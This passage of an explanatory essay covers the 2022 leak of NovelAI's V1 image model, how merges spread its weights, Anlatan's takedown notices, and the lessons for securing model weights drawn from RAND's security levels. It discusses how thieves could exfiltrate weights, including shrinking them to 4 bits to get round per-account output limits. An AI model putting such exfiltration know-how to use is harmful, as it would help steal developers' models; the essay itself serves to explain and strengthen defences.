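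A later merge could also raise the share. Merging the 12.5% model in equal parts with a model that is half V1 produces one that is 31.25% V1. Once many anime models contained some of V1, a person could mix more of it in without using the leaked file.

A third checkpoint allows a different recipe, A + α(B − C). If B is V1 and C is Stable Diffusion, B − C is exactly N, so the recipe can add all of NovelAI's changes to another model without weakening that model's own.

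### Anything V3, OrangeMix and the evidence of descent

Anything V3 and the OrangeMix family were popular anime models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights. Users widely believed that both descended from V1, and community members later made the same claim about most anime models built on early Stable Diffusion. The evidence for these claims varies greatly in quality.

The best way to test whether a model contains NovelAI's leaked V1 is to compare their weights. The tester subtracts Stable Diffusion's weights from each model's to find what each one changed. If the changes are unrelated, they should show almost no correlation across the 860 million weights. If the suspect model is a merge containing 12.5% of V1, its changes should include V1's at about an eighth of their size. The tester also needs an independent anime model for comparison, because two teams that train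 on the same Danbooru pictures may change some weights in the same direction.

A publisher's own account of which models went into a merge is also good evidence, if the publisher kept track. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked one Hugging Face publisher about this, hoping to keep the leaked model out of further fine-tuning. The publisher replied that V1 was not the base but could have come in through merges, and added, "I forgot which models I merged it with." The next version would use only models from outside the leak, such as Waifu Diffusion, an independent anime model. The admission is believable because the publisher gained nothing by it, and it shows that someone could pass on NovelAI's work without knowing it.

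Matching pictures are weaker evidence. Users of the leaked model had a "Hello Asuka" test, in which they generated a picture of Asuka, a character from the anime *Evangelion*, with a fixed prompt, settings and starting noise. The same weights should give practically the same picture, so the test works well for checking a copy of V1. It is less reliable for a merge. Two fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion that start from the same noise often produce similar compositions even if neither contains the other, and a real descendant may have changed enough to produce a different picture.

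The public accusations against Anything V3 and OrangeMix relied on less evidence than this. An anonymous account opened a thread on Anything V3's page titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), and the title also mentions the Asuka test and a $500,000 fine. The account pasted in two takedown notices from Anlatan and claimed that the model's publisher had "confessed", linking to a discussion elsewhere. But the notices are about other people distributing NovelAI's checkpoints, and they mention neither Anything V3 nor a fine. Other users replied that Anlatan had not sent the model's publisher a notice.

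The user ryuuusyutumodelleaked cited a notice of the same date in a thread on OrangeMix's page titled *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*. WarriorMama777, who publishes OrangeMix, closed the thread, but that is not an admission. OrangeMix's recipe would be better evidence, because any merge that includes Anything V3 inherits whatever part of V1 that model contains.

Anything V3 probably descends from V1, given that the leaked model circulated widely and users consistently describe the connection. These threads do not prove it, and they do not show how much of Anything V3 comes from V1.

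### Anlatan's takedown notices

The two notices in the Anything V3 thread date from November 12, 2022. Anlatan sent them to Google about notebooks on Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's machines from a web page. People without a suitable graphics card could use such notebooks to run the leaked model. In one notice, Anlatan complained that it had to supply a Google Drive address because Google's form would not accept a Colab address. In the other, it argued that the notebook's title already showed that its owner intended to distribute the leaked models.

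Anlatan's notice to GitHub followed on November 30. It covered one repository and 23 forks, which are copies that other users had made under their own accounts. Anlatan wrote that the repository contained its server code and linked to downloads of its stolen software, and that this was "the second time" it had caught the same user. Sixteen of the forks had "NovelAI" in their names, but the original was by then called "ImageAI", so the owner had probably renamed it after most of the copies were made.

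GitHub contacted some or all of the repositories' owners and gave them a chance to make changes before it disabled anything. Removing the repositories would have taken some server code off the site and made the model harder for newcomers to find, but it would not have removed the weights, which the repository only linked to. The file-sharing networks had no operator who could take the files down, and people who already had a copy could upload it again. When download links began to fail in October, *新闻* recorded a call for readers to help spread backup links.

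None of these three notices targeted a merged model, although the merges kept V1 in wide use. Proving that a merge contained V1 would have been far more work than pointing to a copy of the original file.

### What replaced the leaked lineage

Models derived from the leaked weights faded because the underlying technology changed. SDXL, released in July 2023, has a denoising network of a different design. V1's weights have no counterparts in it to average with, so they could not be merged into it. NovelAI kept the weights of V3, its own SDXL model, private. The user FAQ *NovelAI Diffusion V3* includes the questions "Will this model leak?" and "Is local dead???", the second reflecting a worry that models run at home could no longer compete.

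Open-weight developers caught up by training on the pictures themselves. NoobAI-XL's developers, for example, built on Illustrious, an earlier open-weight SDXL anime model, and did not need stolen weights. According to Laxhar Lab's *noobai XL Vpred 1.0*, the model's training data included Danbooru pictures up to about October 23, 2024. The Vpred 1.0 version also uses v-prediction, as NovelAI's V3 does.

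V1's descendants had about a year without competition from SDXL, and by late 2024 people who wanted to run an anime model at home had newer ones to choose from. The older merges still work and circulate. NovelAI's official release of V1, which *'anime AI' directory* lists under 2024, had a non-commercial licence, so it did not give anyone permission to sell a merge made from it.

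## What the leak shows about protecting model weights

V1 was a small model with a narrow range, but its theft is one of the few cases in which intruders took the weights of a model that a company was selling and the public got them. The most detailed advice on preventing such thefts is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND wrote it for developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, and gives Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral as its two examples of frontier models that leaked. RAND reasonably leaves out V1, because it was a specialised version of a model that anyone could already download, but much of the advice still applies to it.

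### Weights stored beside code

Anlatan probably kept V1's weights in separate storage from its code. *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出* (stopleakedmodel, 2023), by an anonymous campaigner, also places the break-in at NovelAI's GitHub account and "secondary repositories". If so, storing the weights separately gave them no extra protection.

According to RAND, companies can restrict access to weights more tightly than access to code. Many engineers have to read and change the code every day, but hardly anyone needs to read the weights, because a researcher can usually work through a program that runs the model and returns only its output. A company can therefore restrict access to the weights without slowing down most of its programmers.

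Code also tends to contain keys to other systems. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes to a program) on GitHub expose a password, key or similar secret. At that rate, a project with 3,000 commits would have about 16 that expose a secret. Anyone who copies a repository can search its whole history for these secrets.

A theft at GitHub in May 2026 began with an employee's credentials. An attacker copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories after an employee installed a malicious add-on for a popular code editor, according to PC Gamer's *Devs, be careful what you plug in*. The add-on collected access tokens, which work in place of a password, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*. GitHub replaced its critical credentials on the day it detected the breach, but the attacker already had the copies.

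The other victim was Suno, which makes an AI music generator. The hacker claimed to have infected an employee with a worm and taken credentials for GitHub and cloud services, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. Neither account mentions stolen weights, but a thief would often need cloud credentials to reach them. The stolen code reportedly shows how Suno collected millions of songs for training, much as NovelAI's stolen code showed users how the company had captioned its pictures.

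### How other models got out

Most of the best-known leaks of weights did not require a break-in.

| Case | How it got out | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | someone leaked the research version | weights |
| NovelAI V1, October 2022 | intruders broke in | weights and code |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | someone posted a copy meant for approved researchers | weights |
| Mistral's model, January 2024 | a customer's employee posted it | weights |
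| Claude Code, March 2026 | Anthropic published it by mistake | code |
| GitHub, May 2026 | an attacker used an employee's device | code |
| Suno, 2026 | a hacker used an employee's credentials | code and customer data |

Stability AI, Meta and Mistral had all given their weights to outsiders, and one recipient was enough to make them public. The V1 leak is the only case here in which intruders took weights from a company's own systems. Better protection against intruders would have helped Anlatan but done little for the other three companies, which needed to choose recipients more carefully or let them use the model without giving them the weights.

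The Claude Code leak involved a programming tool that works with Anthropic's models, not the models themselves. A packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of the tool's code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Anthropic also accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, according to the same entry. In this technique, called distillation, an attacker sends a model many requests and trains another model on the replies. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the attacker can imitate the model without access to them.

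### Why size matters

A complete Stable Diffusion checkpoint has about 1.07 billion weights, 860 million of them in the denoising network and the rest in the text encoder and the decoder. At two bytes per weight, the file is 2.14 gigabytes, which a 100 Mbit/s line can transfer in just under three minutes. Training the model took far longer. In the question session that imaginAIry transcribed, Mostaque put the training at 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, at about $4 an hour. The total cost was therefore about $600,000, not counting NovelAI's own training.

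A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is 1,000 gigabytes. Copying it over the same line takes about 22 hours, which gives a company more time to notice. But a data centre may have a line a hundred times faster, which cuts the transfer to about 13 minutes. Size therefore protects a model reliably only if the company limits how much data can leave.

RAND suggests an arrangement in which researchers could run any code on the weights, but each account could output only 1 gigabyte a month and there would be at most 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 would need 20 months to steal the trillion-weight model, but could steal V1 immediately with three.

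The thief could also shrink the file first. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will store each weight in only 4 bits, because models still work fairly well that way. Stealing the larger model would then take 10 months. V1 would fit into about half of one account's monthly allowance, although rounding its weights might make its pictures worse.

RAND acknowledges that output limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous. Some of its experts thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate work.

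Stolen weights are also harder to spot leaving an image service than a text service, because images take up so much more data. V3 was generating 4.8 million pictures a day in 2024. At half a megabyte each, that is 2.4 terabytes a day, and a stolen copy of V3's denoising network would add only about 0.2%. A text service sends a few kilobytes per reply, so a large transfer stands out much more. Instead of relying on traffic volume to detect theft, an image company would do better to let the machines that hold the weights send out only finished pictures.

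Size also affects who can use a stolen model. V1 ran on a home graphics card. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That rules out most hobbyists, but a criminal group or a government could rent or buy the chips.

### Takedowns and the law

After V1 reached file-sharing networks, better security could protect only NovelAI's later models. Even a thief who offers to delete stolen files cannot prove that they are gone. PC Gamer reported that the group that claimed the GitHub theft offered the code for at least 50,000 and promised, "One buyer and we shred the data on our end." The group said it would publish everything if nobody paid.

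Takedown notices can still reduce the number of places where a copy is easy to find. After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic's notices affected about 8,100 repositories, while Anlatan's notice to GitHub listed 24. GitHub can find forks easily because it records which repository each one came from. A website can also recognise an exact copy of a checkpoint by its hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file.

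This check doesn't work on merged models, because changing even one weight changes the file's hash, and merging changes almost all the weights. Even if Anlatan had proved that a merged model contained V1, it would still have had to persuade the website that a share of perhaps an eighth was enough to infringe its rights.

It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. American copyright protects original work by human authors. Anlatan's staff chose the training pictures, captions and settings, but a program calculated the weights. A court might treat the weights as the result of the staff's creative choices or as the output of a mechanical process. V1 is a harder case than most because it began as Stability AI's model, so Anlatan could claim, at most, the changes made by its own training.

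Anlatan's notices did not settle whether copyright protects model weights. The notice to GitHub covered server code, which copyright clearly protects. The two to Google concerned only checkpoint files, and in the copies posted in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* the field for the kind of work reads "Unspecified". GitHub told the repository owners how to file a counter notice. Under US law, a website that receives a valid counter notice generally restores the material unless the complainant sues. Such a lawsuit could have put the question before a judge.

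Trade secret law is another way to protect model weights, since it does not require a human author. It gave Anlatan a plausible claim against the intruders and people who knowingly passed on the stolen files. But the protection depends on secrecy, and it is very hard to enforce against the public once thousands of people have the file.

### Safeguards outside the weights

A hosted service can refuse requests, keep records and ban users, but none of these controls apply to someone who runs the model at home. The NovelAI leak is a weak test of how much losing them matters, because the official service already let subscribers generate explicit pictures. The leak mainly removed the need to have an account and pay for a subscription.

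Safeguards built into the model do not solve the problem either. Stability AI could leave unwanted material out of its training data, but Mostaque acknowledged that users could "train it back in". He said DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures, took about 15 minutes on one A100. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model, whether they downloaded them legally or not.

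The best-documented early misuse involved Stable Diffusion itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the model reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release in August 2022 and that users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. This happened before V1 went on sale, so it is not evidence of harm from NovelAI's leak. No well-documented case of the same kind clearly involves V1 or its descendants.

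That is only mildly reassuring, because running a model at home leaves no record with a company, and people usually can't tell from a finished picture which merged model produced it. Some harmful pictures may well have come from models derived from V1 without anyone being able to trace them.

### Which level of security would have stopped the breach

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and military takeover of a building. RAND also sets out five security levels. Each is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before and includes the measures of the levels below it.

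| Level | Attacker | Attacker's approximate resources | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateur | one person, several days, $1,000 | restricted access, two-step login |
| SL2 | professional opportunist | one person, several weeks, $10,000 | encrypted weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys |
| SL3 | crime group or insider | ten people, several months, $1 million | no direct reading of weights, two people to approve sensitive code |
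| SL4 | leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | physical limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | a top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | weights on an isolated network or in special tamperproof hardware |

The resources in the SL3 row are those of an outside group, whereas an insider may have far less money and skill but already has access. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

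SL2 would probably have stopped the NovelAI breach if the intruders were outsiders. Copies became public within about a day, which fits opportunists better than a government or competitor, which would have had reason to keep the theft quiet. SL2 requires a physical security key as well as a password to log in, so a stolen password would not have been enough. RAND also wants users to confirm with the key again before any sensitive action if more than about a minute has passed since they last did so. This would have limited the use of stolen access tokens like those in the GitHub theft. The weights would have been encrypted, with the decryption keys in a separate system, so a copied storage folder would have been useless on its own.

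SL1 might have been enough against a careless intruder with a guessed password. It is weak against deception because it allows login codes sent by text message, which an intruder can talk an employee into revealing. RAND's experts gave even an amateur a 40 to 60 percent chance of making progress towards the weights by tricking employees at an average technology company with SL1 protection.

No public account explains how the intruders got in, so an employee or contractor may have helped. In that case, Anlatan would have needed SL3, because RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders. SL3 is expensive and requires a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the staff if that is more. That would be hard to justify for a company selling anime pictures, whereas much of SL2 consists of ordinary good practice and services that cloud companies already sell.

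### What the rules require

RAND's levels are advice. In 2024 RAND observed that leading developers' safety policies tied security to a model's risks but did not yet set out concrete measures. Some have since become more specific. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections for its most capable model, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Such limits work much better for large models than for V1.

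The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they secure the unreleased weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

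V1 would have been far below both thresholds. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in the format that developers usually use for training. Over 150,000 hours, that gives:

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

This is about a sixtieth of the European threshold, and the actual figure would be lower because real training runs below the chip's maximum speed. NovelAI's fine-tuning added some computing, but it would have needed dozens of times as much as the original training to reach the threshold. These frontier rules would therefore have left the protection of V1 to Anlatan, although general laws on data protection and commercial secrets can still apply to a small developer.

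### Did the leak do much harm?

There is a reasonable case that the leak did little harm. NovelAI kept its subscribers, went on to train much larger models, and later gave V1 away itself. People with a suitable graphics card got a free anime model to run, change and merge, and they learned a good deal about image models by doing so.

The leak offers stronger evidence of harm to the company than of benefit to the public. NovelAI survived, although nobody outside the company can tell how many subscriptions it lost. NovelAI had already published its methods in a post, and Mostaque referred users to it when they asked about other picture sizes and better handling of prompts. The stolen weights added a ready-made anime model, which was useful for about a year.

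Artists also stood to lose from the leak. Before it, if Anlatan had wanted to remove an artist's pictures from V1's training data, it could have trained a new model without them and withdrawn V1 from its website. Afterward, it could not withdraw the leaked copies, and the company's good recovery did not help artists who objected to them.

The main objection to taking comfort from this case is that V1 was never very dangerous. Stable Diffusion was already public, so the theft mostly let people make better anime pictures. If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, releasing a better model a year later, as NovelAI did, would not make the stolen one any less harmful. Running it might also be cheap. RAND cites an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens for a model like GPT-4, although a thief would first need access to suitable chips.

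This objection is compatible with lighter security for some models. RAND excludes models whose weights are not critical to protect, and V1 is probably one of them. But weights are equally easy to copy however capable the model is, and a developer that waits for a leak to find out whether its model is dangerous will be unable to recover them.
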